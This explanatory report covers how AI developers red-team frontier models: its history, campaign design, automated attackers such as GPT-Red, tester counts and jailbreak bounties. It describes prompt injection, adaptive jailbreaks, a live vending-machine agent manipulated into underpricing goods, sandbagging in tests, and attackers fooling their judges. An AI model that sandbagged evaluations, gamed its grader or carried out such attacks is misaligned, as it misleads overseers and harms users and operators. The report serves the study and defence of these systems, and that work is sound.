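# How frontier AI models are red-teamed: the size of the programmes, the media and agents they cover, and the role of outside evaluators

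## What is red teaming at an AI developer?

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make an AI system behave harmfully or break its safeguards. These safeguards include training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, filters, monitors that look for misuse, and account bans. The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, red-team a model before releasing it and often continue afterwards. Testers may press a chatbot for advice it should refuse, or show a misleading web page to a model that browses for a user, and they record what went wrong. The developer can then retrain the model, add protections around it or hold back the release.

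*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples of what red teaming can find. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found instances where the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. Testers of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, found a category of requests that got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures, and the company strengthened those defences before it released the system.

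An organised round of red teaming, with a scope, a group of testers, chosen versions of the model and a report, is a *campaign*. Some testers work for the developer. A person or organisation outside it that tests the model is an *external evaluator*, and that includes *government institutes*, state bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The period during which outsiders can use a model before its release is their *access window*. Much of what the public learns about any of this comes from the *system card*, the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. (Some developers call it a model card.)

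Many attacks on chatbots aim to find a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to give help it is supposed to refuse. A *universal jailbreak* works across many requests. Testers often report an *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that succeed, which means little unless they also state how many attempts they allowed and how they judged success. An *adaptive attacker* changes the attack in response to the model's answers, which makes the test harder than a fixed list of prompts. The attacker can be a program. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the usual automated arrangement, in which one model writes the attacks, the target answers, and another model judges the answers.

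### Neighbouring kinds of testing

Developers also commission outside work that resembles red teaming but has a different purpose. OpenAI's post *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) divides the company's third-party assessments into three forms: independent evaluations of what a model can do, reviews of the company's own methods, and probing by subject-matter experts. OpenAI treats red teaming separately and writes that it differs from expert probing because it "aims to stress test specific safeguards".

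A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Outside tests of GPT-5 included the Virology Capabilities Test from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the time horizon from METR, a non-profit evaluator, which estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured in human working time. Such a test can give a worrying result without anyone bypassing the model's safeguards. The result depends on *elicitation*, the effort to draw out the strongest performance or the worst failure a system can produce. A model that refuses half the questions will look less able than it is, so developers give some evaluators a *helpful-only model*, a version trained to answer any request, even a harmful one.

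OpenAI gave the GPT-5 evaluators early *checkpoints*, which are versions of the model saved during training and may differ from the public version. It also let several groups read the model's reasoning text to look for *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately underperforms when it detects a test. *Evaluation awareness* is the broader term for a model recognising, or appearing to recognise, that it is being tested.

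Expert probing relies on the judgement of people who know a field. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of biology specialists to try their own scenarios on a helpful-only model, which does not refuse requests. The specialists scored how much its guidance would help a novice, compared with an expert like themselves.

In a methodology review, outsiders examine how a developer tested its model instead of testing the model themselves. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, it fine-tuned the model for harmful ends to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment to repeat that work, so OpenAI asked external assessors to examine its methods and results over several weeks, and it adopted some of their recommendations. This arrangement makes sense, but the reviewers still depended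 on experiments that OpenAI had run.

Safeguard testing checks whether a protection works, and red teaming is one way to do it. The DALL-E case was an example of both. A developer can also test safeguards without a red team. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes automated tests that sent the model prompts about hate speech, self-harm and illicit advice, then used classifiers and human analysis to count the unwanted answers. These tests make it easy to compare one checkpoint with the next, but they mostly catch failures that somebody has already thought of.

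An audit checks an organisation's conduct against an existing standard. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) come close to one in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned a set of corporate promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence on each in the public documents of 16 companies, though a full audit would also require internal records. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work from the security field that says red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about their weaknesses.

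### The bare model and the finished product

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish an AI model, the trained algorithm, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with data inputs, hardware, software and an interface. The meaning of a successful attack depends on whether the tester attacked the model or the system.

If a tester gets dangerous instructions out of a bare model, the model can produce them, and any refusal training it had did not prevent it. A customer might still fail to get the same answer from the finished product, because one filter may stop the request, another may stop the reply, and a monitor may flag the account afterwards. A successful attack on the product is therefore more direct evidence of what users can do today, but a failed one is weak evidence about the underlying model, since a filter may have blocked an answer the model had already written.

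OpenAI's testers had access to an early version of GPT-4 with few mitigations and to later versions with safeguards in development. The company often used the early version to describe risks because it showed the model with the least protection. The experts found the base model, which had not been fine-tuned, hard to use. Ahmad and colleagues write that testing an unprotected snapshot can inform the first decisions about safeguards, but that the findings may be out of date once the developer has added them. Only the live product, which the public is already using, has every protection in place, including the enforcement of usage policies.

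The software around the model matters even more for an *agent*, an AI system that works through a task over many steps and uses tools such as a web browser. This software, called the *harness*, gives the model tools, memory, retries and a working loop. An agent also reads material its user did not write, such as web pages and emails. This exposes it to *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone, not necessarily the user, hides instructions in that material.

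Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue from examples like these in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that testers should attack the whole system, because real attackers target the weakest component, whether or not it is AI. Components that are safe individually can be vulnerable in combination, and a system with the right controls can be secure even if some of its parts are not. The 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cybersecurity red teams that they chart suggest that published research has treated the two kinds of testing separately. None of the cybersecurity papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported the scanning or ordinary software exploitation that a security team would do routinely. Company practice may be broader than the published work.

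### History

Red teaming comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to the Prussian *Kriegsspiel* of 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy in American Cold War exercises. The practice then spread to computer security, and by the 1980s the US National Security Agency had red teams assessing its classified systems.

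OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to red-team GPT-4 in August 2022. It engaged more than 50, and the Financial Times (2023) reported that they tested the model over six months. OpenAI acknowledged that the group leaned towards people with higher education or industry experience and with ties to English-speaking Western countries, which probably affected the risks they looked for. Later in 2023, the company replaced one-off recruitment with a standing pool, inviting specialists to join a Red Teaming Network that it called a complement to third-party audits (OpenAI, 2023). For GPT-4o, in 2024, expert red teaming started on early checkpoints during development, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*.

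Red teaming became a public promise in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. The first, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was a promise of "internal and external red-teaming", and it named misuse, national security and risks to society among the areas to test. Companies undertook to draw on independent experts and to give significant attention to five matters:

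- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as lower barriers to making weapons
- cyber capabilities, such as help in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities
- the effects of tool use and of interaction between systems, including control of physical equipment
- the capacity of models to copy themselves
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

The promise applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, such as GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2. It did not cover a new model slightly weaker than the best of these. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Apple joined in July 2024.

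Most of the first companies to sign the White House commitments already ran internal red teams. KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* reports that the new element was their agreement to let outside experts test systems before release. The Associated Press report *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (PBS, 2023) pointed out that the commitments did not settle who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The commitments also did not define red teaming. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The government later rescinded the order, but Wang and colleagues note that it left the companies' commitments in place.

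Governments also set up their own testing bodies in the same period. The UK and the United States announced AI safety institutes around November 2023, when the UK held the first AI Safety Summit. In November 2024 the United States convened a working meeting of a growing international network of institutes. The British institute took its present name, the AI Security Institute, in February 2025, and the American one became CAISI later that year.

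Red teaming has most recently shifted from chatbots to agents. An early sign was the inclusion of tool use and self-copying on the White House list. Before that, the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, had checked whether GPT-4 could replicate itself and gather resources, and found that it probably could not yet. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a red team for a language model looks for a prompt that produces harmful text, while one for an agent looks for a harmful action, which may come only after a sequence of inputs across several turns, tools and sessions. Testing software is changing too. Microsoft's PyRIT, for example, can now score an attack by the agent's tool calls instead of its words.

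### Disagreement over the term

For security specialists, red teaming needs an enemy. Sinha and colleagues treat the imitation of realistic adversaries as its defining feature, and they want AI red teams to adopt the habits of cybersecurity, such as agreed rules of engagement and coordinated disclosure of flaws. They also report the opposite view, that AI differs in kind from other software and that security's existing structures would hamper a field in rapid change. Their answer, that an attacker takes the easiest path through either, is convincing for prompt injection or the theft of data. It helps less with GPT-4o's imitation of its users' voices, where there was no attacker. (They do accept that AI brings social and psychological harms, and would call in psychologists and sociologists to assess them.)

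People who check content describe something closer to moderation. *Organization Matters*, a 2025 interview study, *Organization Matters* (2025),

 draws on 17 people in China who do red teaming or work close to it. Testers at outsourcing firms spoke of simulating hackers. Several others spoke of checking in advance for harmful output, and a risk-management expert among them compared the job to that of content moderators on the internet. One tester at a social media company worked from an assigned list of keywords, and his team's discussions did not go beyond it.

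Researchers who build test sets disagree in a different way about what red teaming is. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 of them for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*. Twenty saw red teaming as a search through a huge space of possible prompts, and they cared about success rates, coverage and variety. The other two saw it as detecting bad content, which they scored against labels fixed beforehand. All 22 had a background in computer science and only three worked in industry, so the proportions may be different inside the large developers.

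Social scientists ask who does the work and whose idea of harm guides it. Gillespie and colleagues, writing from Microsoft Research, find that the meaning of AI red teaming "remains fuzzy" and study it as a form of labour that involves value judgements and psychological harms like those of content moderation. Their essay reports no new fieldwork. Majumdar and colleagues have the widest definition, and regard red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking. They think it should begin before anyone builds anything, by asking whether the problem needs AI, which would mean that most developers start far too late.

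The vagueness of the term "red teaming" matters when companies use the practice to reassure people. Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises, on models up to GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found no agreement on scope, structure or criteria for success. They concluded that presenting red teaming as a solution to every risk comes close to "security theater". OpenAI had already acknowledged part of this problem in a footnote to the GPT-4 system card, where it called the term confusing and promised clearer language to avoid "false assurances".

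OpenAI's November 2025 post is clearer but departs from the company's earlier usage. A year before, Ahmad and colleagues had listed four purposes for external red teaming: finding new risks, stress-testing mitigations, adding expert knowledge and providing independent assessment. Under that list, scientists who judged how well the o1 models could develop biological experiment protocols counted as red teamers. Under the 2025 wording they would look more like expert probers, so a count of "red teamers" from an older system card may include people OpenAI would now categorise differently.

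## How is a red-teaming campaign run?

A white paper by Ahmad and colleagues describes how OpenAI runs a campaign with outside testers. Before the testing, staff decide which risks to test and whom to invite, choose the model versions testers will use, and supply an interface and instructions. Afterwards, staff sort the findings and build new tests from them. One of the fuller examples in the paper is DALL-E 3, an image generator from 2023.

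### Choosing the risks and the testers

OpenAI's staff begin with threat modelling, working out who might do harm with the system and how. They consider early test results, abilities they expect to have improved, past problems with content policy, and how people are likely to use the product. Ahmad and colleagues want a guiding question for each area of testing: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" In cybersecurity, for example, testers should ask whether the model's help changes an attack's speed, its cost or the expertise it requires.

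The answers shape who is in the group. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous or power-seeking behaviour. For DALL-E 3, it gave more weight to misleading images and to bias in how pictures represent people. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), a summary published alongside the white paper, adds that outside testers of the o1 models tried jailbreaks and prompts about planning real attacks, and examined the models' use in the natural sciences and in AI research.

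Company staff make the first list of risks because they know the model best, and the outsiders can add to it later. But if a risk is missing from the list, the group may also lack anyone who would recognise it. A group of chemists, for example, is unlikely to notice that a model handles a regional political dispute badly. The problem grows as models improve, since testers need more knowledge to judge whether an expert-sounding answer is dangerous. Ahmad and colleagues also point out that testers often have research or business interests, and that early access may give them an unfair advantage.

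### Choosing the checkpoint and the interface

Testing an unprotected checkpoint gives different information from testing the live product, and testers can also work on versions in between. With a partly protected version, they can test the model's refusals, and any abilities added by later training, while engineers are still building the filters around it. A nearly finished version may have the filters but lack account enforcement. Unprotected versions can be hard to supply, because developers do not always train them routinely and may need to do separate engineering work to make them available.

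OpenAI sometimes gives the same testers several versions of a model during a campaign. This helps, but the testers do not see changes made between their last version and the public release. A finished campaign also cannot cover later updates to the live product.

The interface testers use also affects what they find. An API, the connection that programmers use, lets them run attacks from scripts and try a thousand variations of a prompt, which would be hard in a chat window. The consumer product shows them what a customer would see, including flaws in product features that they may miss if they work only through the API. OpenAI has also used feedback platforms that display several answers side by side and ask set questions about each. These platforms produce structured data but steer testers towards particular tasks, whereas a chat window leaves more room to explore.

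### Instructions and records

The instructions describe the model, its known limits, its existing safeguards, the priority risks and how to report results. When OpenAI wants to find new risks, it often leaves the task open-ended. More structured campaigns specify the subject areas, the imagined attackers and the format of the findings in advance. An assigned keyword list, like the one the Chinese social media tester used, is an extreme case of this structure. It makes testers' work easy to compare, but they are likely to miss anything outside the list.

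Testers usually record the prompt and the answer, or the whole conversation, with a category, a severity rating and their reasons for the rating. Ahmad and colleagues list the common elements of these records, and a count of failed attempts is not among them. Without that count, a campaign can show that a failure exists but not how often an attacker should expect to produce it. Tests of agents are harder to document, because the cause of a bad action may lie several steps earlier in a tool's output. Ahmad and colleagues accept that documentation will have to change to capture this.

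### Judging the findings and fixing the model

Once testers submit their reports, OpenAI's teams check whether an existing policy covers each example and whether the output violates it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices created a risk of impersonation, but it was also an ordinary product fault, since the assistant should keep to its preset voice. The testers' recordings helped OpenAI build protections and a test that detects when the model departs from that voice.

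Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and OpenAI may disagree about what is acceptable, and say that OpenAI's teams make the decision. A tester can therefore report something that troubles them and see no change, because OpenAI does not regard it as a failure.

For DALL-E 3, open-ended testing exposed gaps around misleading images, sexually explicit images and images of self-harm. OpenAI took the testers' prompts in some of these areas and had GPT-4 write many more like them. A classifier based on GPT-4 then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had refused each bad request or rewritten it acceptably. The company could easily repeat this test on later versions. Because the test examined only the text going into the image generator, it could not catch a harmful image that came from an innocent-looking request.

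Developers also rerun old attacks as *regression tests*, which check that fixed problems stay fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on its flagship model, then ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. OpenAI also retired two older sets of prompt-injection tests because nearly every recent model passed them.

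Testing a model only with old attacks, such as last year's jailbreaks, can make it look more secure than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported near-zero success rates for attackers. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two of the defences, as few as 1% of the attacks in a fixed benchmark succeeded, but over 95% succeeded once the attacker could adapt.

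Anthropic has also turned human attacks into reusable material. Its "Harmless" dataset contains many attempts by human red teamers to draw out unsafe answers, and OpenAI's researchers later used it to supply goals for an automated attacker. The DALL-E 3 testers' prompts, by comparison, went into OpenAI's own evaluations. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) cites both Anthropic and OpenAI for a common next step, in which the developer rewards a model during training for resisting hostile inputs from human testers, other models or real attacks on live products. Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, think such collections are too small. A model can learn to resist the particular patterns in them and remain vulnerable to an attacker who changes approach.

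### How automated attackers learn

In an automated campaign, an attacker model replaces the human tester, and a judge scores each attempt. The judge may be another language model, a classifier or a simple program that checks for a forbidden action. In the simplest arrangement, the attacker only uses the score to revise its next attempt. In *reinforcement learning*, training also updates the attacker model itself, making the kinds of attempts that scored highly more likely.

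A well-known weakness of this kind of training is that it rewards the attacker for repeating one trick that works. At OpenAI, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* by splitting the task in two. A language model first produced a wide range of goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for the judge. A second model then learned to write attacks for those goals over a series of attempts, and received a higher reward when a new attempt differed in style from its earlier ones. The researchers multiplied the scores for success, variety, closeness to an example and brevity, so that the attacker could not easily score well overall while neglecting one of them.

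They tested the method on GPT-4 Turbo, with smaller attackers about the size of GPT-3.5. An attacker without this training wrote varied jailbreaks that succeeded only 1% of the time. The trained attackers did far better, but the results depended heavily on the judge:

| Training method | Success according to a general moderation classifier | Success at the assigned goal | Variety of attacks | Variety of style |
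|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for success alone | 96% | 0% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Added reward for novelty (an earlier method) | 69% | 1% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, one attempt at a time | 89% | 15% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Full method, repeated attempts with a style reward | 79% | 3% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method succeeded somewhat less often but produced much more varied attacks, as the researchers wanted. Its results on the assigned goal were less encouraging, because the attacker had mostly learned to trigger the moderation classifier and ignore the particular harm it was supposed to elicit. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that an automated attacker can earn its reward by fooling the judge as well as by beating the target. Results also varied considerably between training runs.

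OpenAI later used automated attackers to test a product, its browser agent Atlas. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that the company used reinforcement learning to find and patch ways of hijacking the agent.

### GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a much larger version of the same idea. It began as a copy of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI trained it with about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on a recent production model. Its main task is prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues trained it by *self-play*, in which GPT-Red and a group of defender models learn at the same time.

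Each round starts with an ordinary task for a defender, such as searching the web or editing code. The system chooses a place where a real adversary could plausibly insert an attack, such as a web page or an email, and gives GPT-Red a harmful goal. GPT-Red can try drafts on the defender, see the results and revise them before it submits a final version. Automated checks then reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by altering a file that an outsider could not reach. If the attack passes, the defender carries on with its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the harmful goal, and the defender earns one if it ignores the attack and finishes its task.

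As the defenders improve, old tricks stop working and GPT-Red must find new ones. Training against a single defender often left the attacker with a narrow set of tricks, so the researchers used many defenders. Being able to revise an attack also helps. In a separate experiment, an untrained attacker succeeded more often when it revised after each response than when it made the same number of independent attempts. But GPT-Red has some advantages over a typical outsider. It can often see the probabilities that the defender assigned to its words, and sometimes a full record of the defender's steps.

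Some of the attacks that OpenAI's attacker models found worked only because the judge made a mistake. In one exercise the defender had to avoid emojis and symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the judge counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues call ambiguous cases like this a common trick of their attacker models. People can catch grading errors by reading the results. In a set of attacks written by human red teamers, the only recorded success against GPT-5.6 turned out on inspection to be a grading error.

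OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It had used earlier versions of the attacker since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or since GPT-5.3, according to the company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026). One class of attack that an early version discovered worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6. OpenAI also reports no loss of general ability, which is worth checking because a model can become very hard to attack by refusing everything.

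How robust GPT-5.6 looks depends a good deal on the test. It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which are attacks that come from the user. On the strongest attacks and unfamiliar settings, which the researchers kept out of training, its success rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%. This second set is harder and a better guide to what a determined attacker might achieve, although Wallace and colleagues caution that noise in the labels and rewards sometimes makes a perfect score impossible.

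### What the GPT-6 Astra tests measured

OpenAI used such attackers to test the finished version of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. It ran the jailbreak tests without its production safeguards, such as classifiers, so the results reflect only the model's own resistance.

One test measured the share of a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that Astra refused. The prompts covered biology, violence and cybersecurity, and attacker models, including GPT-Red, had written them to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that older models were bound to do worse on prompts designed to beat them, so the gap between generations partly reflects how the company built the test. Half of the prompts came from a *held-out attacker*, one that had not produced any of Astra's training data. Results on that half are better evidence that Astra had learned more than how to recognise familiar attacks.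 In a separate post about the release, OpenAI gives refusal rates of 91.5% for Astra and 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on its cybersecurity jailbreak tests.

The second jailbreak test was harder. It used adaptive attackers from OpenAI's internal red-teaming exercises, which made their attempts over several turns of conversation. These attackers were also held out from training, and OpenAI describes them as quite different from the ones it trained on. The model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts, n, so the score can only stay level or fall as n increases. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models.

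OpenAI reports that resistance to indirect prompt injection, where the attack sits in material that an agent reads, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The system card does not name the model that scored 96.23%, but it is probably GPT-5.6 Sol, the usual comparison in the document. The scores are averages over *defender queries*, which count each attempt on the model once, so failures fell from about 38 to about 2 in every 1,000 attempts.

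An attacker can keep trying, so their chance of success may be higher than 0.21%. When the outside firm Gray Swan ran its own attacks and counted up to 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate against Astra was 8.5%. The two tests used different attacks, so repetition alone does not explain the difference.

### What people find and what programs find

Programs are better than people at trying repeatedly. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges in Crucible, an online practice environment, and found that automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for manual ones. Only 5.2% of users automated their attacks. Those who chose to automate may have been more skilled, so automation may not explain the whole difference.

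Automated methods with access to a model's internal workings can also discover unnatural but highly effective inputs that human testers often miss, according to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025). An outside attacker without that access may not be able to find these inputs in the same way.

OpenAI recreated the scenarios of a 2025 prompt-injection competition with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the human red teamers. GPT-5.5, which was not trained as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and did considerably better when it could test drafts on the target. Some of GPT-Red's lead over GPT-5.5's untested attacks therefore comes from testing on the target. GPT-Red's training also helped. On ten data-theft tasks outside that training, GPT-5.5 did as well as GPT-Red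 on the easy ones but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

OpenAI also let it attack a live agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order another expensive item and underprice it, and cancel a customer's order.

In all of these comparisons, however, someone had already chosen the setting and the goal. Wallace and colleagues say their result does not make GPT-Red universally better than human red teamers, who may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it never tried. An automated red teamer could miss a problem like GPT-4o's voice imitation, because a program rewarded for making the model reveal a password would have received no reward for reporting that the model had also begun speaking in the user's voice.

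People were still outperforming automated methods quite recently. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition in which more than 500 participants together broke every scenario they faced, while the fixed attacks broke none. In October 2025 the researchers still considered human red teamers the most effective source of attacks tailored to a particular defence. GPT-Red has weakened that claim for prompt injection in familiar settings, but its training focused less on long conversations, images and ordinary jailbreaks. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that human testers still catch things GPT-Red misses, but doesn't give a count, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI would lose by relying on GPT-Red alone.

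## How many people take part, and how much work do they do?

Automated attackers such as GPT-Red work alongside several groups of people. Of these groups, permanent staff have the most information about the model. Much of OpenAI's internal red teaming of GPT-6 Astra drew on the company's safeguard policies and the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it writes before it answers. OpenAI says its external interfaces do not expose this information.

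Invited experts bring knowledge that the staff lack. Ahmad and colleagues record that OpenAI has used them since it launched DALL-E 2 in 2022. Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models*, based on interviews with four of OpenAI's testers, describes teams of dozens of specialists in fields such as nuclear weapons, disinformation and healthcare, who are paid for the work, though some decline the payment.

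Specialist firms sell red teaming as a service. One of them, Haize Labs, tested GPT-4o. Its chief executive, Leonard Tang, told Sherwood News that models need a third-party tester with no conflict of interest. He also said OpenAI had paid for the firm's work and Anthropic was a customer. A firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, though being paid does not make its findings wrong.

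Developers and their suppliers also use contract workers and ordinary users. In the Chinese interview study *Organization Matters*, an e-commerce tester described a large outside team that only labelled harmful content for compliance. A tester at an outsourcing firm said his company recruited especially aggressive users and placed them among its professional red teamers. Bounties and public contests reach people the developer might never have thought to invite. Bounties usually pay only those who succeed.

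### Published figures

Most of the known totals come from OpenAI. About 50 experts tested GPT-4, and the company brought in more than 100 external red teamers for GPT-4o in 2024. They spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, according to the GPT-4o system card. For GPT-5, more than 400 external testers and experts worked over 9,000 hours, according to its August 2025 system card, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025). More than 70 Microsoft experts also tested GPT-5.

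The newest figures mostly measure computing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports over 700,000 "A100e GPU hours" of automated searching for universal jailbreaks. Each is an hour of work by one Nvidia A100 chip, or the equivalent on other hardware, so a single A100 would have needed about 80 years.

In the table, a dash means that no published figure is known.

| Developer | Model or exercise | People or organisations | Amount of work |
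|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, 2022–23 | Over 50 outside experts | — |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, 2024 | Over 100 external red teamers, 45 languages | — |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 2025 | Over 400 external testers and experts | Over 9,000 hours |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6, 2026 | Experts and external testers, number not known | Over 700,000 A100e GPU-hours of automated search |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Four private red-teaming organisations | About 200,000 A100e GPU-hours for part of the automated search |
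| Microsoft | OpenAI's GPT-5, 2025 | Over 70 of its own experts | — |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | — | Automated campaigns of 200 attempts |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 bounty, 2026 | — | Over 1,000 hours |
| Google DeepMind | Recent flagship models | — | — |
| Meta | Recent flagship models | — | — |
| Amazon | Recent flagship models | — | — |
| xAI | Recent flagship models | — | — |

Ranking the developers by this table would be a mistake, because a company with a large internal team but no published headcount would look as though it did no red-teaming.

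The figures also can't be added up across releases, because the same specialist may test several models and be counted more than once. OpenAI writes, for example, that its work with the four firms on Astra builds on long relationships. The GPT-5 total covers all of that model's campaigns and includes "experts" as well as testers, so it may be broader than the GPT-4o count.

Some large numbers in system cards do not refer to red teamers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions nearly 200 early-access partners, who gave feedback on real uses of the model. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders to work out which biological threats to prepare for. Their advice influenced the choice of tests, but the workshop did not involve attacking the model.

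The lower computing figure for Astra does not show whether OpenAI searched more or less hard for jailbreaks in it than in GPT-5.6. The 200,000 hours cover only one measured portion of the work on Astra, and count only the computing that the target model used to answer the attacker models. OpenAI adds that newer attackers, including GPT-Red, get more out of the same amount of computing.

Anthropic's figure of 200 attempts measures persistence, since it shows how many times an automated attacker tried before stopping. VentureBeat compared the Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 system cards and judged both companies' measures valid but incomplete.

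Even a large programme leaves a lot for others to find. Within five days of GPT-5's release, the red-teaming company SPLX had run more than 1,000 attack scenarios against it and scored the default version 2.4% for security. Another firm, NeuralTrust, reported a jailbreak. SPLX's score calls for some caution because the company sells this kind of testing and devised the assessment itself, and GPT-5 did much better once SPLX gave it protective instructions. Microsoft's red team, by contrast, had found that GPT-5 had one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model. SPLX's chief technology officer said the results differed because OpenAI and Microsoft had run a narrow set of tests that businesses would not find relevant.

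### Many people or many hours?

If a developer asks 400 people to spend four hours each on a new model, they do 1,600 hours of work in total. A team of ten working full time for a month, at 160 hours each, does the same amount, although the panel would sound forty times larger in a press release.

If the panel and the team of ten each divide their time evenly among eight risk areas, each group spends 200 hours per area. If the developer gives the panel twenty areas to use its range of knowledge, the panel spends 80 hours on each. The team of ten might choose two areas and spend 800 hours on each.

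Preparation takes a bigger share of the panel's time than of the team's. If every tester needs an hour to read the instructions and learn the interface, the panel spends 400 hours on preparation, a quarter of its total, while the team spends ten. Divided evenly among eight areas, the remaining time is 150 hours per area for the panel and almost 199 for the team.

The panel is still better for some purposes, such as testing a model in dozens of languages, which ten people probably could not do. It is also more likely to include somebody who knows about an obscure danger. The team is better suited to attacks that take weeks to develop.

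The GPT-5 figures work out at an average of about 22 hours per person, or roughly three working days. A few people could have worked for weeks while many contributed only an afternoon. The system card named four priorities for the campaigns: violent attack planning, jailbreaks, prompt injection and bioweapons. Nothing in the quoted passage suggests that OpenAI split the time evenly among them, which would have given each about 2,250 hours.

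### Jailbreak bounties

Bounties come closer to measuring how much effort an attack takes, because participants all have the same goal and the developer can estimate their hours. Anthropic used two to test constitutional classifiers, filters trained from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one jailbreak that would work on ten forbidden questions (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). Anthropic offered up to $15,000, and nobody won it. However, this early version of the classifiers refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

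In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a more usable version of the system. It reported that 339 participants sent over 300,000 messages in about 3,700 hours. Four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and the company paid out $55,000. That is about $15 per hour of participants' work, though most of them earned nothing. The two bounties involved similar amounts of effort, so the different results probably had more to do with the change in the filters and who took part. The earlier result of "no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours" therefore applies to one version of the system and one group of people, and is a poor predictor of results for the next version or group.

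The 2026 bounty on Claude Fable 5 was smaller by this measure. According to HEAL Security, a cybersecurity news site, Anthropic said that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing before launch had produced no universal jailbreak. That is about six months of full-time work for one person. Within days of the release, a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator announced that he had got past the model's safety layers. Both claims could be true, since his bypass may not have been universal. When thousands of people try to break a model, their attacks soon total more than 1,000 hours.

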